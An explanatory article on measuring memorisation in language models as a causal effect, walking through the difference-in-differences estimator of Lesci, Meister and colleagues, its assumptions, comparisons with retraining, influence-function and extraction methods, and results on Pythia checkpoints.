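# Estimating memorisation in language models with difference-in-differences

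## Memorisation as a causal effect

A language model has memorised a training text when it has retained something specific to that text, beyond the general patterns it learned from many texts. Researchers study memorisation to understand how training works, and because models sometimes reproduce training passages word for word, which raises questions of copyright and data protection. A model may predict a sentence well because it trained on that sentence or because the continuation is easy to guess, so good prediction alone does not establish memorisation.

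Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, treat memorisation as a causal effect, namely how much training on a text improves a model's prediction of that text. They estimate it with difference-in-differences, a design from econometrics, using copies of the model that developers saved during training, so the method requires no retraining. The paper won a Best Paper Award at the 2024 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. In a seminar abstract that November, Lesci (2024) compared a finished training run to a natural experiment, because the developers made their choices once and a second run under different choices is expensive.

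### Single-pass training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each of its tokens, and the logarithm of that product is the text's log-likelihood, $\log p_\theta(x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Log-likelihoods are negative, and values nearer zero mean better prediction. With natural logarithms, increasing the log-likelihood by 10 makes a text about 22,000 times more probable.

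To train the model, developers shuffle the data, divide it into batches and process the batches in order. At step $t$ the training program adjusts the parameters slightly, in the direction that lowers the loss $\mathcal{L}$ (the prediction error) on batch $t$:

$$\theta_{\text{after}} = \theta_{\text{before}} - \eta\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{before}})$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. Large models often make a single pass through their data, so each training sequence, or instance, enters this formula at only one step. Lesci and colleagues call that step the treatment step, $g$. Instances never used in training have $g = \infty$ and form a validation set. A checkpoint, $c$, is a copy of the parameters saved after a given step, from $c = 0$ (random starting values) to $c = T$ (the end of training). Any checkpoint can score any text, so a researcher can follow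 an instance's log-likelihood before, at and after its treatment step.

### Potential outcomes

To define the effect of training on a text, Lesci and colleagues use the potential outcomes framework, which goes back to Jerzy Neyman's work on agricultural experiments in 1923 and Donald Rubin's work on causal effects in the 1970s. For every unit, and every treatment the unit might receive, the framework posits the outcome that would follow. Here the unit is an instance $x$, the treatment is training on it at step $g$, and the outcome is its log-likelihood at checkpoint $c$. So $Y_c(x; g)$ is the log-likelihood of $x$ at checkpoint $c$ if training used $x$ at step $g$, and $Y_c(x; \infty)$ is what it would have been if training had never used $x$. Counterfactual memorisation is the difference:

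$$\tau_{x,c} = Y_c(x; g) - Y_c(x; \infty)$$

Anyone with the checkpoint can measure the first term by running the model on $x$. The second term belongs to a training run that did not happen. Every checkpoint from step $g$ onwards includes whatever effect $x$ had, so measuring those checkpoints cannot show what they would have been like without $x$. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Training again without $x$, with every random choice held fixed, would produce the missing model, but it would require a full training run for each text.

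Estimating the missing value for a single instance is difficult, because texts differ in many ways that nobody records. Lesci and colleagues therefore settle for an average over all instances that share a treatment step. Writing $G(x)$ for the step at which training actually used $x$, they define expected counterfactual memorisation as

$$\tau_{g,c} = \underset{x:\,G(x)=g}{\mathrm{average}}\;\tau_{x,c}$$

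which econometricians know as an average treatment effect on the treated. The average is easier to estimate but less informative. It supports claims about a batch and none about a given document, and a few strongly memorised texts can disappear in it among many that had almost no effect.

A model's memorisation profile is the table of its $\tau_{g,c}$ values, with a row for each treatment step and a column for each checkpoint. Entries with $c < g$ are zero because the model has not yet trained on the text. Entries with $c = g$ give instantaneous memorisation, the effect at the treatment step. Entries with $c > g$ give persistent memorisation, and the last column, $c = T$, gives residual memorisation, the effect that remains at that final checkpoint. With invented numbers, a batch used at step 10,000 might show an effect of 8 at that step, 3 at step 20,000 and no effect distinguishable from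 zero in the last column. In their main analysis of Pythia, a family of openly released models, Lesci and colleagues set $T$ at the end of the first pass through the data because the models then began a partial second pass.

### Earlier ways of supplying the missing term

The idea of comparing a model with its counterpart that lacked one example is older than this notation. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined it for classifiers, which assign a label $y$ to an input $x$. Let $\mathcal{A}(S)$ be the classifier that a training algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ produces from a dataset $S$, and let $q_i(S)$ be the probability, over the randomness of training, that this classifier gives $x_i$ its label $y_i$. The memorisation of example $i$ is then

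$$q_i(S) - q_i(S_{-i})$$

where $S_{-i}$ is the dataset without that example. Feldman wanted to explain why accurate models fit even odd and mislabelled examples, and argued that they have to when rare cases make up much of the data: a learner that sees a case once cannot tell a useful rarity from a useless outlier.

Estimating memorisation directly requires retraining the model many times for each example. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated that a dataset of 50,000 examples would need millions of training runs to keep the standard deviation of each estimate below 0.1. They instead trained each model on a random 70% of the data. Any given example was in the training subsets of some models but not others, so they could use the same models to estimate memorisation for every example. They still needed 2,000 models for the image dataset ImageNet.

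Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, carried the procedure over to text. If $S_1, \dots, S_m$ are the random training subsets and $M$ is the share of tokens that a model guesses correctly, their estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{mem}}(x) = \underset{i:\,x \in S_i}{\mathrm{mean}}\; M(\mathcal{A}(S_i), x) \;-\; \underset{i:\,x \notin S_i}{\mathrm{mean}}\; M(\mathcal{A}(S_i), x)$$

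For each of three datasets, they trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters. Each model trained on a random quarter of about two million documents, so about 100 models had seen any given document and 300 had not. As one would hope, a notice about stock options that exists in many near-identical copies scored only 0.036, while an announcement printed in capital letters scored 0.65.

Lesci and colleagues object more to what this method measures than to how much computation it needs. The estimate averages over models that differ in their starting values and data order. They call the result architectural counterfactual memorisation, which describes what a type of model tends to do under a given training recipe. A company that has released a particular model, or a writer whose book was used to train it, may want to know about that model, which can differ from the average. Averaging over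 data orders also discards information about the treatment step, and the earlier studies mostly looked at the end of training. The estimator also assumes that adding one text to the training set has, on average, a negligible effect on how well models predict texts outside it.

Influence functions, a tool from robust statistics, avoid retraining. They approximate the parameters that the model would have had without $x$. In the form that Lesci and colleagues take from *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), with $N$ training instances and final parameters $\theta_T$,

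$$\theta_{-x,T} \approx \theta_T + \frac{1}{N} H_\theta^{-1} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_T, x), \qquad \hat{\tau}^{\,\mathrm{infl}}_{x,T} = Y_T(x) - Y_{-x,T}(x)$$

Here $H_\theta$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and $Y_{-x,T}(x)$ is the log-likelihood of $x$ under the adjusted parameters. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) applied influence functions to memorisation in language tasks. The approximation is good if the loss is strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single minimum) and training has reached that minimum. Language models usually meet neither condition, which can bias the estimate badly. The formula is derived at a minimum, so it also doesn't apply to checkpoints partway through training.

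Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, examined five problematic assumptions behind influence functions and concluded that most can be fixed. The exception was that the parameters of the two hypothetical models diverge as training continues, so influence functions gradually lose predictive power even when training involves no randomness. They still found the technique useful for correcting a model's mistakes by training it for a few more steps on influential examples.

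Extraction tests require neither retraining the model nor computing a Hessian. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, call a string $s$ extractable with $k$ tokens of context if the training data contain a $k$-token prefix followed by $s$, and the model produces exactly $s$ when it is given that prefix and picks the most probable token at each step. For example, a phone number is extractable if it follows "My phone number is" in the training data and the model completes that prefix with the same number. They chose this definition because counterfactual measures would have required training hundreds or thousands of large models.

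In the notation of potential outcomes, let $Y_c(x)$ be 1 if the string is extractable and 0 if it is not. The estimate is then just

$$\hat{\tau}^{\,\mathrm{extr}}_{x,c} = Y_c(x)$$

and it equals counterfactual memorisation only if $Y_c(x; \infty) = 0$, that is, if the model would have failed without training on the string. For a long and idiosyncratic passage this is a safe bet. For a short, predictable string it is not. Suppose the training data contain the numbers from 1 to 30 in order, a shorter version of an example in Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*. Prompted with the first ten, the model supplies the rest, so $Y_c(x; g) = 1$. A model that had never trained on this sequence, but had learned to count from others, would do the same, so $Y_c(x; \infty) = 1$ too. The effect of training on the string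 is zero, and the extraction test puts it at one.

Carlini and colleagues checked for this by giving prompts from the GPT-Neo models' training data to GPT-2, a similar model family trained on a different corpus. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them correctly, against 40% for the GPT-Neo model of comparable size, and its successes were largely number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. Most of what they counted as memorised therefore did depend on the training data. But the missing term is clearly not zero for some kinds of text, and the 6% does not carry over to ordinary text because the sample deliberately over-represented duplicated strings. Extraction can also miss real effects of training. If training makes a text a hundred times more probable but still not the model's top choice, the extraction result does not change, even though the text's log-likelihood rises.

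### Definitions and approximations since 2025

Some later work measures a different quantity. Ghosh and colleagues study training over many passes and propose contextual memorisation, which compares the loss on a string with the lowest loss that a model trained without it reaches at any point in training. Counterfactual memorisation compares the two models at the same point, so the contextual measure is stricter. It never detects memorisation earlier and never gives a higher score. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) moves further from the causal definition and requires a measure that depends only on the final model and the text, not on the training algorithm. It gives the example of a training text that asks for the value of $2^{100}$, which a model may answer correctly by doing arithmetic.

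Other work tries to estimate the same counterfactual with less computation or more exactly. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) returned to influence functions but dropped the convexity assumption. They fix the data order and every other source of randomness, then differentiate through the entire training run to compute the exact derivative of a model's output with respect to the weight of each training example. When they removed random 1% subsets from the fine-tuning data of Gemma-2B, a small language model, predicted and actual test losses had a correlation of 0.97. Like the method of Lesci and colleagues, *MAGIC* estimates effects for one specific model. However, it requires control over the training procedure, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that its validity depends on the training recipe. As *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains, one such derivative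 covers the removal of any subset of the data, but only for a single queried text, so surveying many texts requires many derivatives.

In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) use only the finished model. They split a text into a prefix $p$ and a suffix $s$, and count it as memorised only if both $P(s \mid p)$ and the ratio $P(s \mid p)/P(s)$ are high, where $P(s)$ is the average probability of the suffix after prefixes drawn at random from the training data. If a model completes "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" only because that name is common everywhere, the ratio is low. In the largest Llama and OPT models they tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that earlier criteria would label memorised failed this test. They also retrained models without the passage for each of 50 passages, and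 found a correlation of 0.71 between the ratio and counterfactual memorisation, which leaves about half the variance unexplained. The ratio can also be high without memorisation. For example, "11, 12, 13" is likely after "8, 9, 10" but unlikely after a random prefix.

A compromise is to train two models. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) randomly split a fine-tuning corpus in half, train a target model on one half and a reference model on the other with the same recipe, and subtract the reference model's log-likelihood for a text from the target model's. This cancels out whatever the models would learn from either half. Averaged over random splits and training runs, the difference equals counterfactual memorisation for models trained on half the corpus, so a single pair gives an unbiased estimate. The estimate is noisy, however, because the two models also differ in the rest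 of their training data and in the randomness of their training.

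## The estimator and the assumptions behind it

To estimate expected counterfactual memorisation, a researcher needs a substitute for the log-likelihood that a batch would have had without training. The obvious candidate is the validation set, because the model never trained on it. Write $\bar Y_c(g)$ for the mean log-likelihood, at checkpoint $c$, of a sample of texts from training step $g$, and $\bar Y_c(\infty)$ for the same mean over validation texts. Lesci and colleagues begin with the difference estimator:

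$$\hat\tau^{\,\mathrm{diff}}_{g,c} = \bar Y_c(g) - \bar Y_c(\infty)$$

This estimator is unbiased if all texts are independent draws from the same distribution and are assigned at random to the training batches and the validation set. A batch and the validation set would then have the same expected log-likelihood if the model had trained on neither. Shuffling makes the training batches comparable with each other, but the validation set can still differ from all of them. Developers sometimes remove duplicates from the training data only, or deliberately choose difficult texts for validation. If this makes the validation texts harder to predict, the difference estimator includes the gap in its estimate of memorisation.

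### Comparing changes instead of levels

Difference-in-differences (DiD) compares the changes in different groups over time. Its original form has two groups and two periods. Suppose one US state raises its minimum wage and another does not. The change in teenage employment in the first state, minus the change in the second, estimates the effect of the raise, provided that employment would have changed by the same amount in both states without it. The subtraction removes lasting differences between the states and the effects of events that affect both equally.

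In practice, states raise their minimum wages in different years. Researchers usually handled this with a single regression with a term for each unit, a term for each period and one coefficient for the treatment. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, warn that this coefficient is a weighted sum of different effects, and some of the weights can be negative. One cause is that the regression also compares newly treated units with units treated earlier. This would be a serious problem in a language model because memorisation fades. If a new batch gains 8 from training while an older batch loses 5 through forgetting, comparing the two gives an estimated effect of 13 instead of 8.

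Callaway and Sant'Anna instead estimate a separate effect for each group and period, so effects can differ between groups and change over time. A group consists of all units first treated at the same time. Each estimate compares the group's change since the last period before its treatment with the change over the same periods in units that are never treated. Treatment has to be irreversible, which suits single-pass training because a text the model has trained on still counts as treated even if the effect fades to nothing.

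Lesci and colleagues apply this design with batches as groups and checkpoints as periods:

$$\hat\tau^{\,\mathrm{did}}_{g,c} = \big(\bar Y_c(g) - \bar Y_{g-1}(g)\big) - \big(\bar Y_c(\infty) - \bar Y_{g-1}(\infty)\big)$$

Checkpoint $g-1$ is the last one before the model trains on the batch. When developers saved checkpoints only every thousand steps, as with Pythia, all batches between two consecutive checkpoints form one group, and $g-1$ is the checkpoint saved just before that group.

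### Why the estimator recovers the effect

The argument needs two assumptions. Write $\mathbb{E}[\,\cdot \mid g\,]$ for the expected value over texts used at step $g$, and $\mathbb{E}[\,\cdot \mid \infty\,]$ for the expected value over validation texts. No anticipation means that training on a text has no effect before it happens. For every checkpoint $c < g$,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_c(x;g) \mid g] = \mathbb{E}[Y_c(x;\infty) \mid g]$$

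Parallel trends means that, without training on them, the batch's texts would have changed on average by as much as the validation texts did. For all checkpoints $c$ and $c'$ from $g-1$ onwards,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_c(x;\infty) - Y_{c'}(x;\infty) \mid g] = \mathbb{E}[Y_c(x;\infty) - Y_{c'}(x;\infty) \mid \infty]$$

The proof starts from the definition of the effect, in which only the last term is unobservable:

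$$\tau_{g,c} = \mathbb{E}[Y_c(x;g) \mid g] - \mathbb{E}[Y_c(x;\infty) \mid g]$$

Setting $c' = g-1$ in the parallel trends equation and moving one term across gives

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_c(x;\infty) \mid g] = \mathbb{E}[Y_{g-1}(x;\infty) \mid g] + \mathbb{E}[Y_c(x;\infty) - Y_{g-1}(x;\infty) \mid \infty]$$

By no anticipation, the batch's untreated level at $g-1$ equals its observed level:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_{g-1}(x;\infty) \mid g] = \mathbb{E}[Y_{g-1}(x;g) \mid g]$$

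Substituting both results into the definition leaves only observable quantities:

$$\tau_{g,c} = \mathbb{E}[Y_c(x;g) - Y_{g-1}(x;g) \mid g] - \mathbb{E}[Y_c(x;\infty) - Y_{g-1}(x;\infty) \mid \infty]$$

The estimator replaces each expected value with a sample mean. It imputes the missing counterfactual as the batch's own earlier level plus the validation trend. Equation 20 in the appendix of Lesci and colleagues has a minus sign instead of this plus. This is a misprint, because the next steps of their proof work only with a plus. Their estimator is correct. Callaway and Sant'Anna's derivation has the plus, and *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) also describes the imputed value as the base-period outcome plus an average path.

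An invented example shows the arithmetic, with mean log-likelihoods in nats, the unit for natural logarithms:

| Texts | Before training on the batch | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | −5,120 | −5,030 | +90 |
| Validation set | −5,100 | −5,040 | +60 |

If the model had not trained on the batch, the batch would have reached −5,120 + 60 = −5,060. It reached −5,030, so the estimated effect is 30 nats per sequence. That is about 0.015 nats for each of the 2,048 predicted tokens, or a rise of roughly 1.5% in a typical token's probability. The simple difference gives only 10 nats, because the batch started 20 nats below the validation set. With the misprinted minus sign, the counterfactual would be −5,180 and the effect 150 nats.

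### How noisy the estimates are

DiD also tends to be less noisy than the simple difference, even though it uses four means and the simple difference uses two. Suppose that log-likelihoods vary between texts with variance $\sigma^2$ at every checkpoint, and that the samples contain $n_g$ trained and $n_\infty$ validation texts. The variance of a mean is $\sigma^2$ divided by the sample size, and the variances of independent means add up:

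$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\tau^{\,\mathrm{diff}}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n_g} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n_\infty}$$

For DiD, the relevant quantity is how much each text's change varies. If $\rho$ is the correlation between a text's log-likelihood before and after, the variance of the change is $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 - 2\rho\sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. Hence

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\tau^{\,\mathrm{did}}) = \frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho_g)}{n_g} + \frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho_\infty)}{n_\infty}$$

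(Lesci and colleagues' printed formula has the batch size as the denominator of both fractions, but the second denominator should be the size of the validation sample.) If both correlations exceed 0.5, each term is smaller than its counterpart for the simple difference. High correlations are plausible because a text with unusual vocabulary or difficult grammar is hard to predict both before and after.

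With 100 trained sequences, 2,000 validation sequences and correlations of 0.95, DiD reduces the variance from $0.0105\,\sigma^2$ to $0.00105\,\sigma^2$. If the standard deviation between texts were 500 nats, the standard error would fall from about 51 to 16 nats. An effect of 30 nats would be undetectable with the simple difference but just about detectable with DiD.

The gain is probably smaller for the earliest batches, because their baseline is a model with random parameters, and its predictions depend little on how difficult a text is.

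DiD is not the most precise method if chance decides when each unit receives treatment. Roth and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs*, consider a whole family of estimators,

$$\hat\theta_\beta = (\text{difference after treatment}) - \beta \times (\text{difference before treatment})$$

The simple difference has $\beta = 0$ and DiD has $\beta = 1$. Under random timing, the expected difference before treatment is zero, so every value of $\beta$ gives an unbiased estimate, and the researcher can use the data to estimate which value gives the most precise one. When Roth and Sant'Anna reanalysed a training programme for Chicago police officers, their standard errors were between 1.4 and 8.4 times smaller than those from Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator.

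Language models would probably gain less from this adjustment alone. With equal variances and a common correlation $\rho$, the best choice is $\beta = \rho$, which gives $1-\rho^2$ times the variance of the simple difference. At a correlation of 0.95, this ratio is 0.0975, against 0.1 for DiD. The advantage over DiD matters when the correlation is low. At 0.3, the ratios are 0.91 and 1.4. The gain also depends on random timing, whereas DiD needs only parallel trends.

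### Confidence intervals for a whole profile

The memorisation profile in the main Pythia analysis covers 95 groups, with a checkpoint after each, and so has 4,560 estimates at or after the treatment step. If training had no effect, about 228 of them would appear significant in an ordinary 5% test. Lesci and colleagues avoid this by using the multiplier bootstrap of Callaway and Sant'Anna, which gives simultaneous confidence intervals. In large samples, there is a 95% probability that these intervals all contain their true values.

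The bootstrap approximates how the estimates would vary if the researcher had sampled other texts. The procedure has these steps:

1. Compute how much each sampled text pulls each estimate away from its average.
2. Draw a random weight for every text, with mean zero and variance one. One common choice is −0.618 with probability 0.72 and 1.618 otherwise.
3. Multiply each text's contributions by its weight and average them, which yields a simulated error for every entry in the profile.
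4. Divide each simulated error by that entry's standard error, and record the largest absolute value in the whole profile.
5. Repeat many times, and take the 95th percentile of the recorded values as the critical value.

Each interval is the estimate plus or minus the critical value times the estimate's standard error. A text keeps the same weight at all checkpoints, so the simulated errors preserve the dependence between successive measurements. They also preserve the dependence that comes from comparing every batch with the same validation texts. The model does not have to score any text again.

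The critical value is larger than the usual 1.96, so the intervals are wider and small effects are easier to miss. An entry that is not statistically significant may still be above zero. The intervals account only for the sampling of texts, not for how the profile could change in a second training run with a different data order.

### Do the assumptions hold?

The no-anticipation assumption holds by construction in language model training, since the parameters at checkpoint $g-1$ depend only on their starting values and the batches up to that step. In economics it can fail because people learn of a policy in advance and adjust. An earlier near-copy of a text does not violate the assumption, because the copy raises the baseline whether or not the model later trains on the text itself. The estimate then measures what the later occurrence adds.

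Parallel trends is less certain. Random shuffling guarantees it in expectation between training batches, but not between a batch and a validation set from another source. Lesci and colleagues used Pythia models trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile, a text collection, and took their validation texts from the original Pile's validation set. They argue that parallel trends can still hold despite this mismatch because it requires equal average changes, not equal levels. According to *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), differences between groups don't violate the assumption if their effect on the average outcome is constant over time. Duplicated text may not meet that condition. For example, a model's predictions of licences and standard notices could improve quickly early in training and then level off. The validation trend would then be too steep at first and too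 flat later, so DiD would underestimate memorisation early on and overestimate it afterwards.

Whether parallel trends holds also depends on the scale of the outcome. Suppose the average log-probability of a token rises from −2.5 to −2.4 in one group and from −3.0 to −2.9 in another, so the trends are parallel in logarithms. If every token in a group had its group's average log-probability, the probability would rise by 0.0086 in the first group and 0.0052 in the second, so the trends would not be parallel in probabilities. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, prove that parallel trends holds under every such change of scale in essentially three cases: treatment is as good as random, the distribution of untreated outcomes is stable over time, or the population is a mixture of a randomised part and a stable part. Training changes how well a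 model predicts almost any text, so only random assignment is realistic here. Without it, a researcher needs a reason to expect parallel trends in log-likelihoods specifically, and the same assumption may fail for token accuracy.

Checkpoints from before the treatment step allow a partial test of the parallel trends assumption. If it holds, a batch's average log-likelihood should change by the same amount as the validation set's until the model trains on that batch. Callaway and Sant'Anna developed a formal version of this test and found evidence against the assumption in their minimum-wage study. However, parallel trends before treatment are neither necessary nor sufficient for parallel trends afterwards, and the test may miss violations in small samples. The test is most needed at the start of training, when log-likelihoods change fastest, but the first group has no earlier trend to examine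 because its only baseline is the untrained model.

Later batches could also serve as the comparison group, since Callaway and Sant'Anna allow units not yet treated to be used as controls. These batches come from the same deduplicated and shuffled data, so using them would remove the mismatch with the validation set for much of the profile. But fewer of them remain as training proceeds, and none are left at the end of the first pass. Many questions about a finished model concern residual memorisation, and estimating that still requires texts that were never used in training.

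### Effects of one text on another

A text's log-likelihood depends both on when the model trained on that text and on the rest of the training data. The notation $Y_c(x;g)$ leaves out the second dependence, which statisticians call interference. Zhang and colleagues' retraining estimator assumes that interference is negligible on average.

Much of this interference is harmless because the counterfactual removes one text and keeps the rest of its batch. Validation texts also benefit from the general skills the model learns from that batch, so subtracting their trend removes improvement that the text would have shown without being trained on. Deleting the whole batch would also remove this general benefit, and DiD would leave that part of the effect out.

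Near-copies shared between the training batch and the validation set are a bigger problem. Training on a text also improves the model's performance on any near-copy in the validation set, so DiD subtracts part of the memorisation from its estimate. In the invented example, if 5% of validation texts gained the full 30 nats in this way, the estimate would fall to 28.5 nats. The bias is therefore small unless near-copies are widespread.

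Experiments confirm that training on one text can affect whether a model memorises another. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025), models memorised some email addresses with the help of other texts that shared parts of the address. When the researchers removed those overlapping texts from the latest stage of training and repeated the stage, the models no longer memorised 167 of 177 such addresses.

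Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied the same kind of interaction in Pythia. They divided the change in a text's loss at each update into contributions from every training sequence, plus terms for the optimiser's momentum and for weight decay, which shrinks the parameters. In the 1-billion-parameter model, from about step 256, updates from other data tended to undo the memorisation of sequences that occur more than five times in training. The average influence of these updates was close to zero for memorised sequences with five or fewer occurrences and for sequences the model had not memorised. The study covered 32 sequences of each type. The researchers simulated one update at each available checkpoint, adding the sampled sequences to the batch, so they did not have to find where those sequences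 occurred in training. They left out the momentum term because the Pythia developers did not release the optimiser's internal state.

When the model forgets the batch in this way, persistent memorisation falls, which is part of what DiD measures. But parallel trends may not hold if the training data contains copies of validation texts. The model could memorise those copies and then forget them, so its performance on the validation texts could improve and then deteriorate in a way that it wouldn't on ordinary unseen texts.

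### Why there are no scores for single documents

Subtracting the average validation change from one text's own change gives a DiD value for that text, but this is a noisy estimate of memorisation. Parallel trends is an assumption about averages, and individual texts improve at different rates for reasons unrelated to memorisation. With the figures used above (a standard deviation of 500 nats and a correlation of 0.95), the change for a single text has a standard deviation of about 158 nats, even if training on it has no effect. An effect of 30 nats on one text would be too small to distinguish from that variation, but an average effect of that size is detectable over 100 texts. In Pythia, an instance is a packed sequence that can contain parts of several documents, so even a value for one instance may not describe a single document.

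Researchers can still estimate averages for narrower groups, such as the computer code in a batch, if they have enough samples and comparable validation texts. Callaway and Sant'Anna also require parallel trends only among units with similar observed characteristics, and give more weight to control units that resemble the treated ones. This could correct for known differences between training and validation texts, but not for unmeasured ones.

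The same five researchers also settled for an average effect in a later study, *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025). They used regression discontinuity, another econometric method, to compare word pieces just inside and just outside the cutoff for a model's vocabulary. They found that including a piece in a small model's vocabulary can make the corresponding characters up to 17 times more probable.

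## What the Pythia checkpoints showed

This estimator requires a model's checkpoints, its training data and the exact order of that data. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) released all three for a family of models built for research on training. The family has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each trained once on the Pile and once on a copy without near-duplicates. All sizes processed the data in the same order. Lesci and colleagues used the deduplicated versions, because repeated texts could create spurious patterns of memorisation.

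Training ran for 143,000 steps with 1,024 sequences per batch, or about 2.1 million tokens per step. The deduplicated Pile has 207 billion tokens, so the models went through it about one and a half times. Lesci and colleagues stop their main analysis at step 95,000, which they give as the end of the first pass. Judging by the token count, the first pass ended nearer step 98,700, so their cut-off is slightly early if anything. In the second pass, the models trained on the same documents again, but not necessarily in the same sequences, because the software had packed them differently.

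Scoring every sequence at every checkpoint would have taken too much compute. Lesci and colleagues instead randomly drew ten batches from each macro-batch (the 1,000 batches between two checkpoints) and ten sequences from each of those batches. This gave 100 of the roughly one million sequences in each macro-batch, or 14,300 over the full run and 9,500 in the main analysis. They added 2,000 sequences from the Pile's validation set, after the Pythia developers confirmed that no model had been trained on it. All the experiments ran on a server with a single A100 graphics processor.

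The results cover six Pythia model sizes: 70M, 160M, 410M, 1.4B, 6.9B and 12B. They exclude the 2.8B model because its checkpoints may not match the published data order, in which case texts would be assigned the wrong treatment steps. The 1B model is also missing, and the paper gives no reason.

### The profiles

Lesci and colleagues define the outcome as the log-likelihood of a whole sequence, but the effects they plot are roughly 0.01 to 0.1. Effects that small on a whole sequence would be undetectable with 100 texts, so the values are almost certainly averages per token. If so, an effect of 0.05 makes a typical token about 5% more probable and adds about 100 nats to the log-likelihood of the whole sequence.

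Instantaneous memorisation increases with model size. It is strongest early in training and declines along with the learning rate, which the developers raised over roughly the first 1,500 steps and then lowered along a cosine curve. Lesci and colleagues report a weaker effect while the learning rate was rising than afterwards, but this comparison is based on little data. Only the first macro-batch falls entirely within the rise, and its baseline is an untrained model.

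The "instantaneous" estimate also averages over all the texts in a macro-batch, which the model saw up to 1,000 steps before the checkpoint, and about 500 steps before it on average. If the effect fades quickly, its size immediately after the update is larger than the reported figure.

For persistent memorisation, Lesci and colleagues averaged the estimates by the number of steps since treatment. The 70M model has no persistent memorisation. In the other models, the effect increases with model size and levels off about 25,000 steps after treatment. The researchers conclude from this plateau that developers should put a text in an early batch if they need to train on it but do not want the model to memorise it. However, the average covers fewer macro-batches as the number of steps since treatment grows. The value at 10,000 steps uses 85 macro-batches, while the value at 80,000 steps uses only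 the first 15, from the part of training with the highest learning rates. If the model memorised those early macro-batches unusually strongly or weakly, the average could level off even though the effect for individual macro-batches did not.

Residual memorisation, measured at step 95,000, shows a recency effect. The last macro-batches have the largest estimates, and many earlier estimates are not statistically significant. Lesci and colleagues interpret this as forgetting, but some memorisation probably remains in those earlier macro-batches, too little to detect one batch at a time. With the invented variances from the previous section, the standard error for one macro-batch is 16 nats per sequence, or 0.008 per token. An effect of 0.015 per token would then just miss significance in an ordinary test and fall well short in the stricter simultaneous test. Averaging over many macro-batches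 reduces the noise, and those averages level off above zero.

### What other measures detect

Lesci and colleagues repeated the analysis with two coarser outcomes. Token accuracy is the share of tokens for which the model's top choice is correct. Token rank is the average position of the correct token when candidates are sorted from most to least probable. Suppose training raises the probability of the correct token from 0.20 to 0.25, while two other tokens stay at 0.40 and 0.22. The log-likelihood rises by 0.22 and the rank improves from third to second, but accuracy does not change because the top choice is still wrong.

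In the 410M model, accuracy misses most of the instantaneous memorisation that the other two measures detect, so a claim that a model "did not memorise" a batch depends on the measure used. Accuracy is better for judging whether a model would reproduce a text, while log-likelihood is better for detecting whether training on the text had any effect on the model.

### Learning rate or stage of training?

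Lesci and colleagues write in their abstract that data order and learning rate determine memorisation. In the body of the paper, they more fairly present the learning rate's role as a hypothesis. They suggest that a high rate moves the parameters further, so the model learns more from the current batch and overwrites more of what it learned from earlier ones. Later, when the rate is low, each batch would have a smaller immediate effect, but more of that effect would survive.

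Within one run, this explanation is hard to separate from training progress, because each treatment step has only one learning rate and the rate only falls after its initial rise. Early batches may have large effects because the model still predicts most text badly and has much room to improve. Late batches may have large residual effects because few updates followed them, which would also be true at a constant learning rate.

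Separating these explanations requires runs with different schedules. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025) compares such runs by measuring finished models' loss on each training batch, in the order of training. The batches were random draws from the same data, so systematic differences in loss between positions must come from training. In a 610M model whose learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of training, the loss was lowest on batches from before the drop and higher on later ones. When the rate fell linearly to zero, the loss was lowest on batches from slightly before the end of training.

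They explain much of this with a property of AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models. Its weight decay shrinks the parameters a little at every step, so the final parameters are a weighted sum of all the updates. With learning rate $\eta_i$ at step $i$ and weight decay $\lambda$, the weight of update $i$ is

$$w_i = \eta_i\lambda \prod_{j=i+1}^{T}(1-\eta_j\lambda)$$

A high learning rate at step $i$ increases the first factor, and high learning rates at later steps reduce the product. To match the measured curves, Bergsma and colleagues also had to discount early updates, because these lose their usefulness as the rest of the model changes.

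These experiments support the view that the learning rate schedule matters. They also show that the recency effect has exceptions, since models do not always retain the last texts best. The main Pythia analysis was very unlikely to find such an exception, because at step 95,000 the learning rate was still roughly a quarter to a third of its peak, depending on the schedule's final learning rate.

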